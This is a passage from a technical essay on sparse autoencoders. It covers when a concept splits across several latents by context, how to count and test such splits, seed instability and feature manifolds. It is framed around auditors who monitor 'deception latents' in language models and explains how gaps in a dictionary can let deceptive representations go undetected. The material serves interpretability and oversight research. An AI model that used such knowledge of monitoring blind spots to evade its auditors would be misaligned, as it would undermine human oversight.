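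Training can also keep a general latent under TopK or JumpReLU if the dictionary already has latents that mark the two contexts. Suppose the feature's direction shifts in chat transcripts towards the direction that marks them, and a chat latent is already active on those tokens. TopK limits the number of active latents and JumpReLU penalises it, so making the chat latent somewhat stronger adds no penalty. The general latent then adds one active latent per token, just as a pair of context-specific latents would, but it requires only one new latent in the dictionary instead of two. An L1 penalty would still penalise the chat latent's added strength.

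### A direction that varies continuously

Contexts don't always come in two kinds. A text can be more or less formal or fictional, and a concept's direction could move gradually through a subspace of $d$ dimensions as such qualities change. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how many fixed directions a dictionary then needs, as an argument for a design of their own whose units are whole subspaces. Take all the forms $h$ that the feature can take at a given strength $t$. The $k$-sparse covering number $L^{(k)}(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest $N$ for which some unit vectors $d_1,\dots,d_N$ satisfy

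$$\max_{h}\;\min_{|J|\le k}\;\operatorname{dist}\!\big(h,\ \operatorname{span}\{d_j : j\in J\}\big)\le \varepsilon .$$

In words, every form of the feature has to lie within $\varepsilon$ of some combination of at most $k$ latents. If the feature's forms fill at least a small patch of the sphere of radius $t$ in its subspace, then for every $k$ below $d$

$$L^{(k)}(\varepsilon) \;\ge\; C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

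where $C$ depends on $d$, on $k$ and on the size of the patch.

The proof compares areas. Any $k$ latents span a flat $k$-dimensional region. The points of the sphere within $\varepsilon$ of that region form a thin band, whose share of the sphere shrinks like $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. A dictionary of $N$ latents has on the order of $N^k$ such bands. For the bands to cover the patch, $N^k$ must be at least of order $(t/\varepsilon)^{d-k}$, and taking the $k$-th root gives the bound.

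If the error can be at most a tenth of the feature's length (1% of its squared length) and only one latent is active per occurrence, the bound on the number of latents is 10, 100 and 1,000 for features of two, three and four dimensions, up to constants. In two dimensions, each latent covers directions up to 5.7° on either side, so a full circle takes 32 latents if codes can't be negative, or 16 if they can.

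The bound depends on how many of a token's active latents represent this one feature, and it falls quickly as that number grows. In four dimensions, going from one active latent to two lowers it from 1,000 to 10, again up to constants. Once $k$ reaches $d$, a basis of $d$ directions reconstructs every form exactly, so the feature doesn't have to split. (If codes can't be negative, the basis needs two latents per axis.) A typical SAE has dozens of latents active on each token and could easily use two for a circle. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to activations with noise and other features, but there $k$ counts every latent active on the token. With 60 active latents, the extension covers only features of more than 60 dimensions.

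### Why a basis is not stable under an L1 penalty

An L1 penalty creates an incentive to add latents even when a basis would be enough to represent the feature. Dalili and Mahdavi consider a feature whose forms are spread evenly over the whole sphere of radius $t$, and a dictionary that already contains a basis of the feature's subspace. The penalty shrinks each active latent by $\lambda$. When all $d$ basis latents are active, the reconstruction therefore falls short by $\lambda$ along every axis, leaving a residual of length $\lambda\sqrt d$.

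Now add a latent along the diagonal, the direction that makes equal angles with all the axes. On inputs with positive coordinates its dot product with the residual is also $\lambda\sqrt d$. A latent lowers the loss by becoming active whenever that dot product exceeds λ, so the diagonal latent helps in any subspace of two or more dimensions. The same is true of every other direction in the subspace that isn't an axis. If such a direction has coordinates $c$ in the basis, adding it lowers the average loss by at least

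$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\big(\lVert c\rVert_1 - 1\big)^2 P,$$

where $P$ is the share of inputs on which all basis latents are active with signs that match $c$. For the diagonal in two dimensions, $\lVert c\rVert_1$ is $\sqrt2$ and $P$ approaches a quarter when λ is small, so the gain is at least about $0.021\lambda^2$. At λ = $t/10$ it is at least $0.019\lambda^2$.

This small figure is a lower bound, because it keeps the basis latents at their old strengths. When $t = 1$, λ = 0.1 and the input is exactly on the diagonal, the two basis latents have strength 0.607 each, for a loss of 0.131. If a diagonal latent is available, the best code uses only that latent, at strength 0.9, for a loss of 0.095. The basis latents are then inactive on an input they used to represent. If context moves the feature around its subspace, an auditor who watches only the basis latents will miss the concept in contexts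 near the diagonal.

Dalili and Mahdavi also show that training can reach this split in small steps. If the spare latents start out as copies of basis latents, an arbitrarily small rotation of one copy lowers the loss. In Dorrell's analysis, the number of latents a very wide dictionary can use depends on how many distinct rays the data occupy, where a ray is a direction at any strength. A feature that occurs alone and points in a different direction in each of three contexts lies on three rays, but one whose direction varies continuously lies on infinitely many, so it can keep splitting as the dictionary grows.

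Real activations combine many features, so almost every token's activation lies on its own ray. Taken literally, the argument implies a dictionary with one latent per token, which would explain nothing. Actual dictionaries are far too small for that, and each context-specific latent takes up a place that could have gone to a latent for another concept.

### Independent tokens and a constant budget

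Context usually persists from one token to the next, but Lubana and colleagues found that SAE training implicitly uses a prior in which the codes of different tokens are independent. They interpret the squared error as a negative log-likelihood under Gaussian noise, and the penalty as the negative logarithm of a prior over codes. All the common designs sum their penalty or constraint over tokens, and a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the prior has a separate factor for each token.

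The assumption of independence is one reason the general latent does worse in the two-context example. Suppose the feature is present on all 500 tokens of a chat transcript. The general latent with its correction adds 0.366 more to the code per token than the context-specific latent does, or 183 in total. Yet the correction only indicates that the text is a chat, which doesn't change after the first few words. Under a prior in which contexts persist, the correction would add little to the code once the context was established.

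Lubana and colleagues also derive a result about the number of active latents, $K$. Suppose activations lie on a smooth manifold and, around some point, vary in $m$ independent ways. If $K < m$ and the error is low, some inputs in that neighbourhood must have different sets of active latents. This is because any fixed set of $K$ latents can only produce reconstructions in a $K$-dimensional flat region, which cannot match data that vary in more than $K$ ways. They also state the result for $K = m$, but their proof does not cover that case, and a feature that varies only in strength is a counterexample, because its local dimension is one and a single latent can reconstruct it throughout.

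Two inputs with different sets of active latents may still share most of them, so this kind of switching need not remove every latent the contexts have in common. The result also does not specify how close the two inputs are. The covering bound is more informative about this distance because it includes the tolerance.

It is also unclear how often real activations meet the condition. The condition concerns the number of ways an activation can vary locally, but the measured rise in dimension along a text comes from an effective rank, which counts the directions that activations at one position span across many texts. These two numbers can differ greatly. For example, a curve that winds through 50 dimensions has a local dimension of one.

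### From the theorems to real contexts

These theorems are about features whose direction varies for any reason, and none of them mentions context. They apply to context only to the extent that it changes a concept's direction in the way they assume.

The least realistic assumption is the evenly filled sphere, which requires a concept to point in every direction of its subspace equally often. The covering bound needs the concept's directions to fill only a patch of the sphere, but that patch must have the sphere's full dimension. If a single quality of the context, such as formality, moves the direction smoothly along a 60° arc, six latents cover the arc to within a tenth of the feature's length, however many dimensions the arc spans. If three independent qualities each moved it through a similar range, covering it would take hundreds. The bound therefore grows quickly with the number of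 independent ways context moves a concept. The factuality experiments can't measure that number because they compared a few contexts at a time, such as honest and deceptive instructions. Their results are equally consistent with a handful of separate directions and a continuous range.

Both L1 analyses also assume the best possible code for each input, which a real encoder may not find. Dorrell tested how well the idealised theory describes an ordinary SAE trained on GPT-2 small. The theory gives conditions that any two latents must meet at an optimum, though meeting them doesn't prove that the dictionary is optimal. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, no pair broke the conditions on web text like the SAE's training data, which suggests that training gets reasonably close to the ideal. Some pairs did break them on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, a latent that fires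 on occasional French loan words in English text was active across much of the French Wikipedia.

TopK dictionaries have no L1 penalty, so the proof that a basis is unstable doesn't apply to them, as Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge. A TopK dictionary gains by splitting a feature only when its budget of active latents is tight. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this on synthetic activations with known subspaces by counting the latents that made up 90% of the contribution to one feature. For a 16-dimensional feature, halving the budget from 64 active latents to 32 raised the count from about 32 to 647. For a four-dimensional feature, the count stayed near 8. The lower counts are twice the dimension, as expected from a basis with two latents per axis. Reconstruction also got worse under the tighter budget, so some of the increase may come from a generally poor fit. Still, the pattern agrees with the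 covering bound, in which high-dimensional features split first. It also suggests that TopK dictionaries will split features more in long texts, where more features are active at each token and the budget stays the same, though the experiment didn't test that.

A split feature also needs more training data, because each latent has to see examples from its own part of the range. If one latent is active at a time, Dalili and Mahdavi show that giving each of $N$ latents at least one example, with probability $1-\delta$, takes at least

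$$(N-1)\,\ln\frac{N(1-\delta)}{\delta}$$

occurrences of the feature. For 1,000 latents and a probability of 95%, this is about 9,800. SAE training runs use hundreds of millions of tokens or more, so a common concept will reach that number easily. Deception in Portuguese code comments may not, and a dictionary could then have a well-formed family of deception latents with a gap exactly there.

An auditor who finds one latent per context can't conclude that the model's own directions changed between contexts. If $m$ is the direction for truth and $e$ is the direction for the planned answer, the two-context example also fits the fixed-direction account of honest and lying models. The activations are the same in both descriptions, so training favors the same dictionary, with one latent for truth when honest and another for truth when lying. By Dorrell's conditions, separate latents for truth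 and for the planned answer would be stable if each varied over its full range while the other was absent. The training data would have to include such cases, for instance tokens where the model represents a statement as true but isn't about to answer anything.

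## Counting how many latents share one concept

A dictionary may have several latents for deception, each active in different contexts, and an auditor who monitors only one of them will miss the rest. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) first described this kind of splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of increasing width, from 512 latents to over 131,000, on a one-layer language model. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger one had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Either the model has three similar features that the small dictionary combined, or the larger dictionary split one feature so that fewer latents are active at once. The count is the same in both cases, so it can't show which explanation is right.

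### Adding latents to a probe one at a time

The usual test for splitting is k-sparse probing, which needs labelled examples of the concept. It first fits a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on all the latents and ranks them by the size of their weights. It then fits a second regression on only the top $k$. If adding the next latent clearly improves the classification, that latent probably covers occurrences of the concept that the others missed.

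Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, applied this test to the first letters of words, where the correct label is always clear. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name a word's first letter, recorded the activation on the word, and encoded it with dictionaries from Gemma Scope, an open collection from Google DeepMind. They raised $k$ from 1 to 15 and counted a split whenever the F1 score rose by more than 0.03. (F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, the share of positive classifications that are correct.) In one dictionary, F1 for the letter L rose sharply when they added a second latent, because one latent fires on words with a lowercase l and the other on those with a capital L. F1 for the letter N hardly changed. Splits were more frequent in sparser dictionaries, which fits the theory that allowing fewer active latents encourages splitting.

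Chanin and colleagues chose the 0.03 threshold by looking at curves like the one for L, and it limits what the test can find. Suppose $n$ latents each cover an equal share of a concept's occurrences, with no overlap and no false alarms. A probe on $k$ of them has a recall of $k/n$ and

$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{n+k}.$$

With two latents, adding the second raises F1 from 0.67 to 1. With 64 or more, no added latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, so the test misses the most severe splits. It can also miss a rare context. If the other latents cover everything else perfectly, adding a latent for a context with less than 5.8% of the labelled occurrences raises F1 by less than 0.03. An auditor should therefore collect equally many examples from each context and track recall separately in each one as $k$ grows.

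F1 can also jump without a split. If a deception latent also fires on fiction, adding a fiction latent with a negative weight raises F1 by removing false positives. Only latents that have positive weights and add recall belong in the count. Some of those will match the concept by accident, since a dictionary has tens of thousands of latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the best single latent classified concepts about as well when core parts of the SAE stayed frozen at random values as when the SAE was fully trained. Running the same search on such a partly random dictionary gives a baseline. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) notes that latents found through probe weights predict a category, but only an intervention can show that the model uses them.

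### Moving latents between dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAE stitching, a method that needs no labels, to find out what a larger dictionary adds to a smaller one trained on the same layer. The method inserts a latent from the larger dictionary into the smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent is novel, meaning it carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

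Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues compare decoder directions instead. They class a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary is below a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma Scope. They link the remaining latents to the ones they resemble and swap each linked group as a whole. A group with one latent from the small dictionary and three from the large one is a split, as in the base64 example. On GPT-2, they went from 768 latents to 12,288, doubling the dictionary size each time. Adding the novel latents and swapping the groups both reduced the error on average, so the larger dictionaries contained new information as well as finer divisions of what the smaller ones already had. Some groups linked one large-dictionary latent to several small ones, which suggests a combination of concepts, and Leask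 and colleagues examine those with a second SAE trained on the decoder directions.

When a concept changes with context, a "novel" latent can represent a concept the smaller dictionary already has. In the earlier example of a rare context whose direction is 60° from the common one, a small dictionary has just one latent, almost exactly along the common direction. A larger dictionary might add a latent for the rare context, with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the old one. At a threshold of 0.4 the added latent counts as a repeat, but at 0.7 it counts as novel, and stitching would present the same concept in a new context as a new concept. An auditor can catch this by running the novel latents on labelled examples from each context.

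### Checking whether context decides which latent fires

Once the auditor has a group of latents for a concept, the next step is to find out whether context determines which of them fires. Latents that divide a concept by context seldom fire on the same token, so grouping latents by how often they fire together, which helps with some continuous concepts, won't find them. The auditor needs examples with known contexts. If $z_j$ is the strength of latent $j$ and every context has equally many examples of the concept, the share of the latent's activation energy that comes from context $c$ is

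$$s_j(c) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2 \mid c]}{\sum_{c'} \mathbb{E}[z_j^2 \mid c']}.$$

A latent that covers the concept everywhere has similar shares in all contexts, while a latent specific to chat transcripts has nearly all its energy in chat. To score the whole group, let $J$ be the latent that fires most strongly on an example and $C$ the example's context. The ratio $I(C;J)/H(J)$, mutual information divided by entropy, is the fraction of the uncertainty about $J$ that knowing the context removes. If one latent fires most strongly on 90% of prose examples and another on 90% of chat examples, the ratio is 0.53. Shuffling the context labels shows how large the ratio would be by chance.

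Even a high ratio doesn't prove that context is the cause. If an auditor compares program code with prose and finds that one of the two L latents fires in code and the other in prose, the reason might be that code has more capital letters. The same words have to appear in both contexts for the comparison to show an effect of context.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure shares of energy instead of counting latents. Their method assigns the energy of each latent in one dictionary to latents in another that fire on the same tokens, while keeping the total mismatch low. In an idealised case where one dictionary cleanly splits a general latent from the other, each part receives exactly the share of energy it covers. These shares distinguish an even split from one in which a second latent handles 1% of cases, though those few cases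 may be the ones that matter in an audit.

They then tested whether the matches between dictionaries depend on topic, using SAEs that differed only in their random seed. In a one-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, disagreement between the dictionaries was 2.6% higher on passages about family than on passages about animals. For individual pairs of latents, 91 of 120 tests rejected the hypothesis of equal shares for both topics. Nearly two thirds of the overall difference came from changes in how much energy each latent had, and the rest from changes in which latents fired together. In three larger models, with ten seeds each, the overall difference was indistinguishable from zero. This null result is weak evidence about any single concept, because opposite changes can cancel in such an average, and in GPT-2 they partly did.

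### One concept in images and text

Vision-language models provide the clearest test of whether a dictionary splits a concept across several latents because the concept's direction changes with context. A model such as CLIP turns an image and its caption into two vectors in the same space and is trained to bring matching pairs together. The context here is whether a vector came from an image or text, which is always known, and captioned images supply many pairs with largely the same content.

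In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied four such models: CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2. They trained one SAE on image vectors and another on text vectors, then looked for latents that fired together on matching pairs. If a concept had the same direction in both, these latents would have the same decoder direction. More strongly correlated latents had closer directions, but even above a correlation of 0.8 the typical distance stayed clearly above zero. The image and text latents for baseball had a cosine similarity of 0.58, an angle of about 55°, and those for policemen were 60° apart.

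The difference between images and text may account for only part of that angle. Two SAEs trained on images alone would also differ somewhat, and that difference is the baseline for these distances. The baseball latents also had a correlation of only 0.67, perhaps because a photograph of a game shows grass and uniforms that the caption doesn't mention.

Lee and colleagues studied a single SAE trained on concepts whose image and text directions differ. They proved that if features are very sparse and the dictionary has at least two latents per concept, reconstruction error is lowest when each concept gets one latent for images and one for text. With fewer latents, some directions must share a latent, and training merges those that lie close together, even if they belong to different concepts. In their experiments on artificial data with known directions, a shared dictionary merged a concept's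 image and text directions when they were close but not identical, and its error rose.

Dictionaries trained on real models split in the same way. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) reports that most latents fire mainly on images or mainly on text. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found the same division with TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries in four models. Image and text vectors also lie in separate regions of the space, and this gap could cause splitting by itself, since a shared SAE has only one offset for both. But many single-modality latents were nearly perpendicular to the directions that separate images from text, so the gap probably doesn't explain all of the splitting.

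To show that the separate latents belong together, Lee and colleagues matched them one to one by their correlation on paired inputs and used the resulting codes to search for captions. On CLIP, the correct caption came first for 16.0% of images, compared with 6.1% for a shared dictionary of the same total size and almost the same error. Without the matching, the separate dictionaries scored zero. Forcing images and text to share latents during training, with a penalty like the one proposed in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026), gave 7.1% and raised the error from 0.090 to 0.105. On classifying ImageNet pictures, however, the penalty did slightly better than matching, at 26.6% compared with 25.1%. In the theory, a strong enough penalty moves both directions onto one latent at the bisector, losing as much accuracy as in the earlier two-context example.

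These results are good evidence that an SAE divides a concept among latents when the model represents it with different directions. They are much weaker evidence of how often directions differ inside a language model, because CLIP uses separate networks for images and text, which are less likely to share directions than a single network that processes both prose and chat. An auditor can still apply the matching method to a language model by writing the same statements as prose and as chat messages, then looking for latents whose activation strengths correlate across the pairs.

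### Fragments of one object

A concept can also be split across several latents within a single image. Vision models divide an image into patches and compute one activation for each, much as language models do for tokens. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* shows dictionaries in which different latents cover adjacent patches of the same object, and the latent for the object doesn't activate on some patches in the middle. Training treats patches as independent, just as it does tokens, so it doesn't favour latents that cover a whole region. Yet in the vision model DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image.

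The paper's alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits each code into a part that should agree with neighbouring patches and a part for local detail. On artificial data, it recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, its latents matched labelled concepts better with all four sparsity methods, though it reconstructed fine detail less well. The artificial data are the stronger evidence because the right answer is known, whereas a method that rewards smooth codes will produce smoother maps whatever the model represents. Changing only the SAE's assumptions fixed much of the problem on the artificial data, so the SAE itself causes some of the fragmentation. The split between images and text probably reflects real differences in the model.

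### When a split is a mistake

Chanin and colleagues don't regard the two L latents as a problem. Both are easy to find, and a separate latent for capitals is useful for some purposes. The dictionary in the earlier example, which splits punctuation and keeps no general latent for it, is more worrying because the general category may be the one that affects the model's behaviour, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

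The joint probe on raw activations helps tell these cases apart if it is trained with each context left out in turn and tested on that context. If it passes, the model has a general representation of the concept, but the dictionary has no single latent for it. If it fails where separate probes for each context work, the split more likely reflects a difference in the model.

The latents need a similar test, in which the auditor fits a probe on the group using all contexts but one, then measures its recall in the remaining context. If this probe misses the concept there but a probe on the raw activations finds it, the group is too incomplete to rely on, because either another latent covers that context or the dictionary fails to capture the concept in it.

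The remaining question is whether the latents have the same effect on the output. Removing each latent in turn and comparing the changes in output across the same inputs can't settle this. Suvorikova and colleagues show that, to a first approximation with a fixed map to the output, the similarity of two latents' effects on this measure can't exceed the similarity of their firing patterns. Latents that divide a concept by context never fire together, so they score zero even if their effects are identical.

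The auditor can avoid this with a swap. In a chat transcript, the auditor removes the chat latent's contribution and adds the prose latent's direction at the same strength. If this changes the output far less than removal alone does, the two directions are interchangeable in that transcript and the split is redundant. If it changes the output as much as removal does, the later layers treat the directions differently. That could mean there are two concepts, or one concept that the model reads along a different direction in each context.

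A single latent's effects vary between contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in many prompts given to Gemma 2 2B and compared the changes in the scores of possible next tokens. In all three types of SAE, few latents had effects that pointed in a consistent direction. A difference between two latents' effects is therefore evidence of a real distinction only if it is larger than the variation in a single latent's effects between contexts.

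### Training again with another seed

A split that appears in one dictionary may be absent from another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the latents one to one and called a pair shared if both its encoder and its decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and the figure fell to 30% in a larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other dictionaries. Many of the unshared latents had convincing labels, so a good label doesn't mean another run would find the same latent.

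Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 to measure how often each latent reappears. They also compared SAE types, with 16,384 latents in each dictionary:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of other runs | Latents found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
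| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

The matching rule uses only decoder directions, and a latent may match any latent in the other dictionary. Longer training at first reduced the share of latents that almost never reappeared, but that share levelled off at about 8%. Those latents fired less often and mattered less for reconstruction and prediction. Many of them responded to fragments of words or to punctuation.

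The L1 dictionaries are the most reproducible, even though in theory an L1 penalty encourages splitting. Both can be true because a concept can split the same way in every run. If a concept has just two directions, any run with enough latents should find both. If its direction varies continuously, many placements of the latents are equally good, and runs with different seeds may end up with different ones. Comparing seeds may therefore help an auditor tell these two cases apart.

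An experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues with artificial data supports this. They built 32-dimensional activations from 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 whose directions all lay in one plane. Dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane was more reproducible than the latents within it. In GPT-2, the unstable latents of one dictionary also spanned much the same subspace as those of another. But that subspace is spanned by well over a thousand latents and takes up roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions, so its stability is weak evidence about the subspace of any one concept. An auditor can test a single concept directly by finding its group of latents in several dictionaries and measuring how much of one group's span lies within the spans of the others.

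Dictionaries with similar test scores can also have different latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a strict match in the 500-million-token dictionary rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, while accuracy with a single latent per concept stayed close to that of the 500-million-token dictionary. A list of deception latents therefore applies only to the dictionary it was made from, and the auditor has to repeat the count whenever someone retrains that dictionary.

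## Recovering a continuous concept from a group of latents

Some concepts need several latents even if context never affects those concepts. Weekdays, for example, are arranged in a circle, which a single direction can't represent by varying in strength. Years, colours and temperatures also range over many values. To recover such a concept, an auditor has to find a group of latents and read them together.

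Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found early examples. They sorted the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity and rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time. In separate clusters, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also have circles for days and months, and use them in calendar arithmetic. When the researchers replaced an activation's position on the circle with another day's, the model's answer to "Two days from Monday is" shifted towards the day two days after the substituted one.

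### Activations as sums of manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues extend the usual sum of directions to concepts like these. In their model, an activation is

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i),$$

where $S$ is the small set of concepts present, $m_i$ is a point on the manifold of concept $i$ (its value on this token), and $f_i$ places that point in activation space. If every manifold is a ray, this is the ordinary linear picture. The number of ways a concept can vary may be smaller than the dimension of the subspace that holds it. A position on a circle is a single number, but the circle needs a plane.

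A dictionary captures a manifold if one fixed group $G$ of latents, no larger than the dimension $k$ of the manifold's subspace, rebuilds every point on it to within a small error:

$$\Big\lVert x_m - \sum_{i \in G} z_i(x_m)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x_m \text{ on the manifold.}$$

This would be ideal for an audit, because the same few latents would fire for every value of the concept, and an auditor could tell the value from how strongly each one fired.

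Bhalla and colleagues proved when capture is possible. Suppose the dictionary contains $k$ latents that span the manifold's subspace, and let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine between any two decoder directions. If

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

and the dictionary rebuilds points on the manifold with an error of at most $\lambda$, then an ideal search for codes captures the manifold to within a constant multiple of $\lambda$. For $k=2$ the limit is 1/3, so no two decoder directions may be closer than 70.5°. For $k=3$ it is 1/5, or 78.5°.

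This condition is strict enough that a dictionary with two latents 60° apart, like the pair in the earlier two-context example, fails it. The proof also allows negative codes, which SAEs don't. Two latents with nonnegative strengths can only reach the wedge between their directions, so a full circle around the origin needs at least three. Among any three directions that surround the origin in a plane, some pair has an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, which is above the limit. The theorem therefore describes what a good dictionary would do but gives little assurance that a trained one does it.

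### Three latents that tile a range

Suppose a model represents temperatures from 0 to 40 °C along a quarter of a circle, with 0 °C at $(1,0)$ and 40 °C at $(0,1)$. A dictionary has a "cold" latent along the first axis, a "hot" latent along the second and a "mild" latent halfway between them. These are the strengths when only neighbouring latents fire:

| Temperature | Cold | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
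| 0 °C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 °C | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 20 °C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 °C | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 40 °C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reconstruction is exact. The mild latent alone isn't enough to tell 10 °C from 30 °C, but the whole group is. Averaging 0, 20 and 40 °C, weighted by the latents' strengths, gives the temperature to within about 0.2 °C.

The cold and hot latents could represent the whole range without the mild one, but adding it lowers the L1 penalty, as adding the diagonal latent did in the earlier analysis of a basis.

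Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of solution tiling, and it has two forms, both of which can give a low reconstruction error. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold and rarely fires together with the others. In dilution, several latents with overlapping ranges fire for each value, but the group contains many more latents than the subspace requires.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a deployed model, tracks the number of characters in a line so that it can break lines at a fixed width. The counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve in six dimensions. The dictionary is a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that works across several layers. Ten of its latents tile the curve, with two or three active at a time. For example, one fires between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between 45 and 65.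 Together, the ten latents rebuild the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. The paper also reports that some of these latents split further by the document's line width. The width is part of the context, so this dictionary divides a concept by both its value and its context.

### Measuring capture when the answer is known

Bhalla and colleagues first built artificial activations to find out which outcome training produces. They made six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, and placed the resulting 48 manifolds in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus slight noise. They then trained TopK dictionaries with 512 latents, setting the number active at once to values from 3 to 25.

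Their main measure, the restricted R², tests whether a few latents are enough for one manifold:

1. Encode the mixed activations and keep those in which the manifold is present.
2. Choose the decoder direction that explains the most variance in the manifold's true contribution, remove what it explains, and repeat until there are $n$ latents.
3. Set every other entry of the codes to zero and decode.
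4. Compare the result $\hat m_j$ with the true contribution $m_j$ on each activation $j$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \lVert m_j - \hat m_j \rVert^2}{\sum_j \lVert m_j - \bar m \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar m$ is the average contribution. A value near 1 when $n$ equals the dimension of the subspace indicates capture. The strengths come from the SAE's own encoder, so a group can fail even if its directions span the right subspace.

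Capture was best at a budget of about 4 active latents. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared latents and the dictionary shattered the manifolds. With more, redundant latents fired for each point. An optimum of 4 is surprisingly low, because the four manifolds in an activation span about ten dimensions on average, and four latents can't span all of their subspaces. In a separate analysis of which latents fire together, the groups were cleanest at budgets of about 8 to 16, which is closer to what the definition of capture suggests.

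The test was also easier in one respect than a test on a real model, because the 48 subspaces have only 126 dimensions in total. They nearly fit into the space without overlapping, and 512 latents are enough to have two per dimension with about half left over.

### Dilution in Llama

For the test on a real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of the Pile. The dictionaries had about 33,000 or 66,000 latents, and they kept only the dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance. They then applied the restricted R² to concepts such as temperature (roughly a line), days (a circle), years (a helix) and colours (a curved surface).

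None of the SAE types gave compact capture. The variance explained kept rising as the researchers added latents, and it levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the manifold's dimension. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. Most dictionaries represented calendar years with some latents for the decade and others for the final digit, which fire on one year in every ten. An auditor looking for a latent for 1987 might find only latents for the 1980s and for years ending in 7.

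The data for most of these concepts came from a single sentence template, such as "They are {age} years old." So dilution appears even when the context hardly changes, and a group chosen with one template may need more latents to cover the same concept in other contexts.

Dalili and Mahdavi observed something similar in Mistral 7B. They selected 77 latents for their response to month names. The 12 that contributed most accounted for only 28% of the total activation, whereas a single unit of their subspace design represented the whole ring of months.

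### Whether manifolds use up the dictionary

If a common manifold can always reduce its error a little by taking another latent, it may leave too few for rarer concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treated this as an allocation problem. Feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and has a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ when it gets $n_i$ latents. Training then minimises

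$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

They assumed that frequency falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and loss as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary 100 times as large would cover about 25 times as many features.

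Those values are within the range of Michaud and colleagues' rough estimates. Their estimates of $\beta$ came from hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, where the feature always has the same strength. When they let the strength vary, their SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension, one for each sign. Real features vary in strength, so this is good evidence against the worst case, though Michaud and colleagues leave open whether it arises in practice. The Llama results don't settle this either, because they show that dictionaries use many latents for one manifold, but not whether rarer concepts lost latents as a result.

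### Finding the group afterwards

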